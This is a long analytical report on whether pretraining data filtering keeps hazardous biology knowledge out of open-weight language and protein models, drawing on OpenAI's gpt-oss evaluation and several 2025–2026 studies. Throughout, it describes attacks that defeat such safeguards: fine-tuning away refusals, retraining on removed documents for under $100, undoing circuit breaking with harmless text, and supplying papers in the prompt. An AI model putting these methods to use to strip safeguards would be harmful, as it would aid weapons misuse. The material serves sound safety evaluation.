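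Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. A model that can search the web can look up some of what a filter removed from its training data. The scores therefore measure gpt-oss with web access, which is the right way to estimate what an attacker could do but a poor way to find out what information is missing from the model's weights.

OpenAI also did not test the most direct attack on a filtered model, which is to train it on the removed documents. Wallace and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and say that restoring the documents might have raised the model's capability further. OpenAI had built the filters and could presumably have recovered what they removed, while an outside attacker would first have to find the material. The study therefore gives no estimate of how much protection the filter provides against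 someone who already has those documents.

OpenAI had not announced that it removed comparable knowledge about cybersecurity, but malicious fine-tuning still achieved little in that area. The retrained model scored below o3 on hacking challenges, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The retrained model failed mostly because it managed time and tools poorly, which brief specialised training did not correct.

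### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues looked for the effect of downsampling by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed-weight OpenAI model that performs similarly on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data mixture as for gpt-oss, and compared the results.

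gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the expected gap did not appear. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the downsampling "did not have a substantial effect", and added that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology text.

The second conclusion is only partly reassuring, because if extra biology text makes little difference, OpenAI gained little by removing it, just as an attacker would gain little by restoring it. The conclusion also applies only to the kind of text that OpenAI downsampled. The filters removed different documents, chosen because they were hazardous, and restoring those could have a larger effect.

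The comparison is weak evidence even about downsampling, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in much more than their biology data. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and o4-mini 23.4%, which OpenAI attributes to gpt-oss's smaller size. On HealthBench, a test using realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b did much better than o4-mini. The downsampling may have lowered gpt-oss's biology scores while something else in its training, such as its emphasis on science, raised them. One could also argue, consistent with the same published results, that gpt-oss can't have lost much biology if it keeps up with o4-mini there despite a worse memory for facts.

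OpenAI's tests could also easily miss a modest loss of knowledge. Some have margins of error several percentage points wide, and TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so a single answer is worth nearly two points. GPQA is also a slightly imperfect measure of general ability because it includes biology questions. If training on less biology data lowered the GPQA score too, gpt-oss's biology knowledge would still appear in line with its general ability.

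A controlled ablation would have avoided most of these problems. In an ablation, a developer trains the same model twice and changes only one thing, here the share of biology data. Doing this with gpt-oss-120b would have taken another 2.1 million processor-hours. But gpt-oss-20b needed just over a tenth as many, so training a second copy would have cost around half a million dollars at the price assumed above, a small sum for OpenAI.

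Wallace and colleagues conclude from the comparison that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but the difference they identify between the models is the downsampling. They do not say whether o4-mini's data had also passed through the GPT-4o filters that OpenAI reused for gpt-oss. If it had, both models would lack the same documents, and their similar scores would not show whether the filters worked.

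Greenblatt would have hoped that a filter aimed at virology would greatly lower a model's score on SecureBio's virology test, and he saw no sign that it had. He guessed that the filtering did very little, though he gave roughly a 40% chance that it had a big effect. His argument is stronger for text that teaches virology than for the narrower material OpenAI may have been targeting, because a filter could remove instructions for enhancing a pathogen and leave nearly everything a model needs to diagnose a failed cell culture.

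A commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned the scores more generally, saying that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on well-known benchmarks and that less familiar tests by outsiders placed it below o4-mini. Greenblatt thought this plausible. If it is true, the two models were never equally capable in general, so there is no basis for using the remaining difference between them to estimate the effect of biology data.

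The comparison suggests at most that halving some biology data probably does not make a capable model bad at biology. This is consistent with the near-chance scores that O'Brien and colleagues reported, since they removed the flagged documents entirely. The two groups also used different tests. OpenAI's main biology tests reward reasoning about experiments, while WMDP-Bio mostly measures knowledge of particular facts, which a filter should affect most.

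### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on the model's capabilities, which it assessed under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the framework's High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning study and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning.

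gpt-oss may have fallen only slightly short of OpenAI's High threshold. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Greenblatt was not convinced that OpenAI's tests ruled out gpt-oss having met the threshold. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that people would later judge that it had, and a 35% chance for o3.

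OpenAI's other reason was that the marginal risk looked small. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so attackers would gain little from the release. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. The argument became stronger when Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work. They came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but in OpenAI's own follow-up tests they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

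Data filtering had no clear role in either argument. OpenAI tested the model after filtering its pretraining data, so any resulting loss of capability would have lowered its scores. But an unfiltered model with the same scores would also have passed. OpenAI listed filtering among its safety measures but did not claim that gpt-oss would have been too dangerous to publish without it.

It is debatable whether the tests could support such a decision. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post, who had worked in a biology laboratory, pointed out that growing a virus takes manual skills that are hard to write down and that existing tests only partly measure. The commenter doubted that anyone really knew how much biological risk such models posed. A model could be less useful than its scores suggest to an attacker who lacks these skills, but that doesn't show how much it would help someone who has them.

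Greenblatt tentatively supported the release, although he estimated that it would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. He thought it would save more lives than it cost in the longer run, and he expected groups such as Redwood to do better safety research with the model. His estimate is a personal guess, but it shows why he objected to judging a release only by the risk it adds to that of existing models. If every developer uses that standard, each can release a model as dangerous as the last one, and none is held responsible for how dangerous the models have become.

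Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually bring freely available models to the High level without a large jump in any one release. They advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

### What the 2025 baselines mean now

All the models in OpenAI's comparison are now old. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, and RAND's 2026 evaluation compared open-weight models with a much stronger generation of closed ones. OpenAI's finding of low marginal risk applies to August 2025, and o3 is no longer a guide to what a leading model can do.

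This probably means that gpt-oss adds less risk than it did. Someone looking for help with a weapon now has better models to choose from, so removing gpt-oss from the internet, if that were possible, would achieve little. Any filtering in gpt-oss is also less valuable now, because an attacker who notices a gap in its knowledge can switch to a model that may not have that gap.

If OpenAI compared a new model with today's open-weight models, it could publish something far more capable than gpt-oss and still report a small marginal risk. The High threshold does not rise as open-weight models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach it. They thought developers would then need new safeguards, such as models that resist retraining for particular tasks, along with wider investment in society's defences against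 biological and other threats. Such a developer could also rely on data filtering, but it would need to show that the filter kept the model below the threshold, which OpenAI did not have to show for gpt-oss.

There is no clear sign that OpenAI has yet faced this choice. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several new GPT models but no open-weight ones, and its *Product News and Updates* from late October to 10 November lists none either. In August 2026 the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its own chip, according to *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. Earlier that year, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for a successor trained on newer data in a post titled *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*.

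This evidence suggests that gpt-oss was still OpenAI's main open model a year after its launch, but does not rule out a smaller or more specialised open-weight release between August 2025 and the summer of 2026. If gpt-oss was still the main one, the brief descriptions from August 2025 remain OpenAI's fullest account of how it filters data for open-weight models.

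## How well filtered models withstand retraining and retrieval

The main evidence that filtering still protects a model after publication comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who retrained their own filtered models on the kind of text the filters had removed. OpenAI never did this with gpt-oss. The experiments measured tamper resistance, which is how much retraining or internal modification a safeguard withstands before the unwanted capability appears. No safeguard of this kind can hold forever, because anyone with enough text and computing power can teach a model any subject, so what matters is how much of each an attacker needs.

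### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, which had defined the filter's target. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all of the weights and twice using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

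These conditions favoured the attacker, because the WMDP questions come from papers in the same collection used to retrain the models. Even so, the filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times longer than models with the best existing post-training safeguards. They could still relearn the subject, but they did so slowly.

Earlier tests of this kind were much shorter. O'Brien and colleagues list ten previous studies that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest ran for 3,000 steps on only 1,000 examples, and six stopped at 500 steps or fewer. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss may have been more extensive than any of them, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of steps.

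Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since challenged this result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they retested two of these models and argue that the measured resistance may not come from the missing knowledge. Their retraining runs were short, at 293 steps with three random seeds, and they accept that filtering can still be useful. But if they are right, the 10,000-step figure describes how the models fared against one attack, and a developer cannot treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

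### Comparison with circuit breaking

The main alternative to filtering in the study was circuit breaking, which developers apply to a finished model. To disrupt the model's processing of a hazardous subject, they train additional weights on hazardous and harmless text. The training aims to preserve the internal activity that harmless text produces and to make the activity from hazardous text unrelated to what it was before. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because an earlier comparison by Che and colleagues (2025) had found it the most tamper-resistant method available. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge and then trains against it.

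Without any attack, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. When the researchers trained the models on biology papers, circuit breaking failed much sooner than filtering. It also failed quickly when they trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

Fine-tuning on harmless text may matter more in practice, because organisations routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents. A company could accidentally remove circuit breaking this way and then pass the model on. An attacker could do the same on purpose, without finding any hazardous text. Harmless fine-tuning probably has this effect because a circuit-broken model still holds the hazardous knowledge, and almost any change to the weights can disturb whatever is blocking it. A filtered model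 has much less of this knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

Filtering did not win every comparison, however. In the table, a good result means that the model scored low on WMDP-Bio.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no attack | 34–35%, against 43% for the unfiltered model | Slightly better than filtering |
| Cloze, no attack | 24–27%, against 36% for the unfiltered model | Slightly worse than filtering |
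| 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt | Better than no defence | Better than filtering |
| Computer-generated prefix that encourages correct answers | Better than circuit breaking on average | Worse than filtering |
| Disturbed internal activity, multiple choice | Worse than circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | Best result, with latent adversarial training |
| Disturbed internal activity, cloze | Best result | Worse than filtering |
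| Retraining on biology papers | Resists for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Retraining on Wikipedia text | Unaffected | Fails quickly |

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models without changing their weights. They searched for a disturbance to a model's internal activity that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbance to other questions. The attack worked well on multiple-choice questions, which surprised them, but failed on the cloze version, in which the model can't compare the options. They suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests without restoring their knowledge of biology.

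Other scores in the study make this plausible. On the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Models evidently keep considerable test-taking skill after biology papers are filtered out of their training data. This is a reason to trust the cloze scores more, although it doesn't prove that the attack recovered nothing.

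Developers can also combine filtering with circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models better resisted attacks that put sample questions in the prompt or disturbed the models' internal activity, and they did about as well on everything else. The combination improved resistance to retraining slightly, if at all. This fits the other evidence that circuit breaking mainly protects against people who use the model as published, while filtering also offers some protection against people who change it.

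### What the attack costs

The 10,000-step retraining attack was long compared with earlier tests but very short compared with pretraining. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion on which the models had trained. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, while pretraining one of the models took about 15,632 processor-hours on the similar H100.

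| | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model | 15,632 | about $31,000 |
| Retraining it for 10,000 steps | 34 | about $70 |

This estimate assumes the same rental price as the one for gpt-oss, though an H200 may well cost more. At double the price, the attack would still cost about $140. If computing were the only obstacle to misuse, a filter that adds $70 to the cost would be worthless.

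O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands. Doing a hundred times as much fine-tuning as they did would cost about $7,000 at the same rate, less than a quarter of what pretraining cost. But the attacker would have to either train on the same papers 200 times, probably with sharply diminishing returns, or find a hundred times as many papers.

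### Whether good data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a lack of high-quality data, rather than of computing power, may limit attackers. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, roughly 3,000 times the computing cost of the attack. They infer that a suitable training set could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. WMDP is also a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and experts who could assemble a truly dangerous collection are presumably harder to find and less willing to help.

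In the conference version of their study, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the retraining attack with documents that their filter had removed. They took the 80,000 documents from the annealing data that their classifier rated most hazardous and compared 150 million tokens of them with the same amount of WMDP papers. The removed documents worked less well, particularly on the cloze questions, so an attacker with roughly relevant text does worse than one with exactly the right papers. The researchers think the gap would probably close if the attacker had everything the filter removed.

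The $200,000 figure overstates the obstacle, though. It covers cybersecurity as well as biology, and it includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The experts mainly decided which papers mattered, and language models can increasingly help with that. Filtering pipelines already do this kind of sorting, and an attacker could use one to collect hazardous documents instead of discarding them. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern when they decided not to release the text they had removed.

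The comparison between the two sets of documents is also hard to apply to a real attack. The WMDP papers had an advantage because the test questions came from them. An attacker who already had the documents that answered their questions would have less need of a model that had memorised them.

Missing data is a real barrier to a lone novice, who may not know which papers to look for or how to tell a reliable procedure from a bad one. But the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could afford to build a dataset like WMDP several times over. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on a hazardous dataset relates to how well it works. Until someone measures this, the argument that attackers will struggle to get the data is a reasonable guess for novices but weak for anyone else.

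### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

If filtering alone leaves a subject too easy to relearn, developers could try to make the model learn it more slowly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this by training models to become worse at predicting the removed text. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in. Their models had 113 million to just over 1 billion parameters.

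The researchers first used an ordinary document filter to remove the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. They kept the most strongly medical of these, equal to 5% of all tokens, as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on these examples, which made the model worse at predicting the next word in them. The ordinary steps kept repairing any damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

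Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on everything. They compared their method with document filtering alone, filtering of individual tokens, and the unlearning method RMU applied to an already filtered model.

| Millions of tokens needed to undo each method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
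|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as many tokens as the model with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because most safeguards have to work on much larger models. The side effects were modest. General text prediction hardly changed. The largest suppressed model lost somewhat more ability in biology than the model with filtering alone, but less than the models with token filtering or RMU.

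However, the absolute numbers are very small. Glarou and Jaggi's attacks defeated every method, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. If PubMed papers are about as long as those in the WMDP forget set, the attacker needed roughly 16 papers to undo the filter and 340 to undo the suppression, few enough for a determined person to collect in an afternoon.

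These counts are not directly comparable to the 305 million tokens that the Deep Ignorance models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi treat a safeguard as undone when the model predicts medical prose as well as the unfiltered model does. A model can probably reach that point by learning the vocabulary and conventions of medical papers, well before it has learned enough facts to answer questions. Answering questions about particular facts is closer to what a biosecurity filter is meant to prevent.

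Suppression looked less effective on medical questions. At the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones, as intended, but by then they did no worse than models with token filtering. A bad classifier also does more harm with suppression, which may train the model against a mislabeled harmless document that an ordinary filter would only leave out.

An optimiser, the program that updates a model's weights, keeps a running record of recent changes to guide the next one. In a side experiment, Glarou and Jaggi shared one record between ordinary training and suppression, and the models appeared far worse at medicine than with separate records. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. A low score at release therefore gives little idea of how long a safeguard will last, and a developer has to attack the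 model to find out.

### Supplying the missing information

Filtering and suppression both limit what a model stores, but they don't stop it from using information it is given. Someone can paste a hazardous document into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool that finds one.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 forget-set papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They gave the models the test twice, once "closed-book" with only the question and once "open-book" with the abstract supplied.

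When given the abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them less likely to answer correctly from it, presumably because the abstract triggered the same scrambling as any other hazardous text. This is the best argument for combining the methods, since each covers a weakness of the other.

The combination of filtering and circuit breaking failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstract. It probably failed because fine-tuning weakens the circuit breaking and the abstract then provides information that the filter removed. No defence they tested withstood this attack, which requires no new technique.

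In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues reply that such attacks probably give limited help, because a person could use the search tool directly without the model. This is convincing for the test they ran. They designed the questions to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, so anyone who could supply the abstract could also have read the answer in it.

The reply is weaker for the tasks people now give AI agents. An agent can run hundreds of searches, discard irrelevant results, compare papers that disagree and explain a method to someone who couldn't follow the original. A person who can search may still lack the months of study needed to make sense of the results. OpenAI's researchers credited web browsing with part of the retrained gpt-oss's gains in biology, which suggests that a model can be more useful with a search tool than without one.

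A filtered model might also lack that background. If a filter removes most of virology, the model may be able to copy a sentence from a virology paper but not judge whether the method would work or why it failed. In that case, filtering would still protect against the more worrying uses, even if the model had a search tool. The open-book test can't show whether this is so, because its answers were in the text. A more informative test would compare how well filtered and unfiltered models, given the same difficult papers, solve a problem that none of the papers solves.

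### Knowledge and propensities

Filters for toxic and generally harmful text have sometimes made models easier to manipulate, unlike filters for precise scientific knowledge. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025, not the team behind WMDP) both found this, and suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on data that had passed through the filter and one on data that had not. In one attack, they fine-tuned the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, they put examples of compliance into the prompt. They then made 250 new harmful requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each answer was an attempt to comply and whether the attempt succeeded.

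The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking worked well on both models. These results are nearly the reverse of those for biology, where filtering resisted retraining and circuit breaking did not.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way. If a filter removes nearly all the documents that contain a fact, the model has nowhere else to learn it. Novels, news reports and online arguments contain plenty of insults, so a model will probably learn to be rude even if a filter removes the most toxic websites. Complying with requests is more general still, since developers train models to do it.

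Under their explanation, the other two teams could also be partly right. Examples of abuse may help a model recognise abuse and decline to produce it, but a model doesn't need to know how to enhance a virus to refuse to explain how. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily, which fits this view. But the direct evidence about propensities comes only from small models.

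The distinction limits what developers of open-weight models can expect from a filter. A biology filter might leave a model willing to help with a weapon but bad at it. It would do nothing about harassment or fraud, which require little specialised knowledge. Hacking probably falls in between, because particular vulnerabilities are precise facts, but finding new ones depends largely on general programming skill, which few developers would want to remove.

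### From small research models to leading ones

The Deep Ignorance models are much weaker than the models companies release today. They handle only text, were not trained to follow instructions, and do not reason at length before answering. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, to save computing power for more filtering experiments. On the harder set of 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, scored 65%. The filters therefore had less knowledge to keep out than they would in a commercial model, even one of the same size.

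Filtering may work less well on the most capable models. Such a model may learn more from the documents that a filter missed, and it may deduce some of the removed information from textbook biology, which no developer would filter out. An attacker may also need fewer examples to retrain it, and Rathi and Radford saw hints of this in their larger models.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Filtering reduced medical knowledge more in Rathi and Radford's larger models, and the protection that suppression provided in *DETER* also grew with model size. But these models were far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of size in models that process protein sequences, for which nobody had previously tested whether filtering resists tampering.

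The attacks are also likely to improve. O'Brien and colleagues say their results are only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, and that different methods would probably recover more. They fine-tuned the models to predict scientific papers and then tested them with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss rewarded the model for completing specialist tasks and browsing the web, which is closer to how companies now train their best models. Nobody has published results from that kind of attack on two large models that differ only in whether a filter removed hazardous documents from their training data. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini came closest, but those models differed in many other ways.

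## Which other open-weight releases filter their data

Filtering is most common in biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary writing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls it the "safeguard of choice" for such models and gives Evo 2 and ESM3-open as examples. It is much less clear how common filtering is among general language models. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous subjects out of the data for gpt-oss, but Meta does not mention such filtering in the release documents for its two open-weight models of 2026.

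### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are smaller than leading language models, so others can easily retrain them. The main biosecurity concern is that a model that is good at modeling viral sequences could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

Brixi and colleagues (2026) trained Evo 2, a genome model, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion covers every virus that causes disease in people, livestock or crops, but not viruses that infect bacteria.

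Hayes and colleagues (2025) left many viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model. They found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins.

The effect of filtering on Evo 2 is harder to judge because nobody has trained an unfiltered version for comparison. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, but without that comparison it is unclear how much of the filter's effect they reversed.

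### A controlled test in protein models

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and other institutions published a study that makes this comparison for protein models. They trained 23 models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models share the design of ESM-2, a widely used family that learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. Each trained on about 315 billion tokens from a public collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences.

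The researchers compared unfiltered models with models trained under four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

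The second filter is similar to the rule used to filter Evo 2's training data. The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, because a model might learn about viruses from them. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models only on unfiltered data and on data filtered with each of the two broadest filters.

They tested the models in three ways. The first was to hide one amino acid at a time in unfamiliar proteins and measure how much probability the model gave to the right one. The second was to predict the effects of mutations. For a mutation that replaces amino acid *a* with *b*, the model's score is

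score = log p(*b*) − log p(*a*)

where both probabilities apply to the same hidden position. A low score means that the model finds the mutant implausible. The researchers ranked mutations by this score and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. In the third test, they checked whether the model's internal activity showed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

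Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 15% lower. The error on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats at any size. In the largest model, removing all viruses cut the average correlation for viral mutations by 0.124. It also made the model 2.8 percentage points worse at finding contacts in viral proteins and slightly better at finding them in other proteins.

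Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the filtered models improved less with size on viral mutations. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196. With all viruses removed from the training data, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering medical text had a larger effect on larger models.

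However, the loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviral mutations but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviral mutations best, so filtering had more ability to remove there. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins in general, and filtering might have a larger effect on a model that would otherwise be good at them. But the study provides little evidence that filtering made these models less useful for work on influenza mutations.

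In the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of fitness (how well a mutated protein does its job) more than predictions of stability (whether the protein holds together). A model can probably learn much of what makes a protein stable from non-viral examples. The greater harm to fitness predictions is mildly encouraging, because someone trying to enhance a virus would presumably care a lot about fitness.

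Narrow filters achieved much of the effect of broad ones. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. Narrow filters also mainly worsened predictions for the families they removed. A model apparently learns to predict a viral family mostly from that family's own sequences rather than from related viruses. The researchers think this supports proposals to restrict access to data on dangerous pathogens, which would limit what any developer could train on.

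### Restoring the missing viruses for under $80

The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences for 5,000 steps, using about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. At every model size, average performance on viral proteins returned to the level of the unfiltered models in predicting both sequences and mutation effects.

| Parameters | Computing needed to restore viral sequence prediction (exaFLOPs) | Cost at $4 per processor-hour |
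|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations. The ranges reflect how often the researchers tested each model during fine-tuning. Restoring the ability to predict mutation effects took less compute, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would not matter to an attacker.

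The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, but larger models needed more overall. Although they improved faster with each step, they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. This contrasts with one of Rathi and Radford's results, in which larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining. The protein study suggests that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. That seems optimistic, because even if a model ten times larger cost fifty times as much to restore, the total would be only about $4,000.

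A shortage of good hazardous data may hinder attackers on language models, but it is hardly an obstacle for those working with biological sequence models. Public databases list sequences by organism, so an attacker can collect viral proteins as easily as a developer can remove them. The study therefore leaves the cost of finding sequences out of its estimates.

Even harmless fine-tuning brought back some of the ability. When the researchers trained the largest models further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, the filtered model's correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Still, a biologist who adapts a filtered model to non-viral proteins may partly undo the filter by accident. O'Brien and colleagues saw no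 such effect when they fine-tuned their filtered language models on Wikipedia text, perhaps because general knowledge is less useful for facts about pathogens than general protein chemistry is for viral proteins.

The study trained each model only once, used a single model design and stopped well short of the number of steps in the original ESM-2 training. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so longer training might have made filtering look more effective. None of the tests measures how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus. These limitations are reasons to treat the exact figures cautiously, but they don't make the filter an adequate safeguard against a skilled attacker. The study concludes that the filter is not robust by itself and that controls on the models or the data may also be necessary.

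### What developers of language models disclose

Most developers of language models filter their data in some way, but usually for reasons other than removing hazardous knowledge. They remove duplicates and badly written pages to improve the model, and illegal material such as child abuse images to comply with the law. These filters would keep a virology paper, because it is legal and well written. So if a developer says only that it filters its data, readers can't conclude much about whether the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

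The protein study says that filtering of dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses) is widespread in production models. It cites the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, and the paper on Dolma, a public text dataset. But it doesn't describe what those filters removed, so it is hard to say how many would count as biosecurity safeguards.

| Release | Disclosure | What is known about the filter |
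|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Filters a hazardous subject | Removed genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| ESM3-open | Filters a hazardous subject | Removed a large set of viral proteins |
| gpt-oss | Filters hazardous subjects | Reused GPT-4o's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters; error rates unpublished |
| Llama 3 and Gemma 3 | Some filtering, purpose unclear | The protein study cites them as examples without giving details |
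| Muse Glimmer | None in the model card | Meta reported filtering for Muse Spark, the model that Glimmer learned from |
| Muse Spark Open | None in the release announcement | Meta reported filtering for the original Muse Spark |

The table leaves out several important open-weight families, including NVIDIA's Nemotron, Mistral Large 4, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek V4. Their developers may also filter data, and may have disclosed it. Even for the models in the table, a lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that the data was not filtered, since a company may filter its data and see no benefit in saying so.

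Test scores provide some indirect evidence. Meta published the following results for Muse Glimmer and three other open-weight models in Glimmer's model card.

| Test | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| SecureBio's virology test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

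If any of these developers had filtered biology as broadly and successfully as O'Brien and colleagues did, its model should have done badly on WMDP-Bio. All four scored about 85% or more. Test-taking tricks can explain only part of these scores. Unlike the research models, these models can also reason at length before answering, so they may work out some answers from general biology. Still, the most natural explanation is that they learned most of what the test covers.

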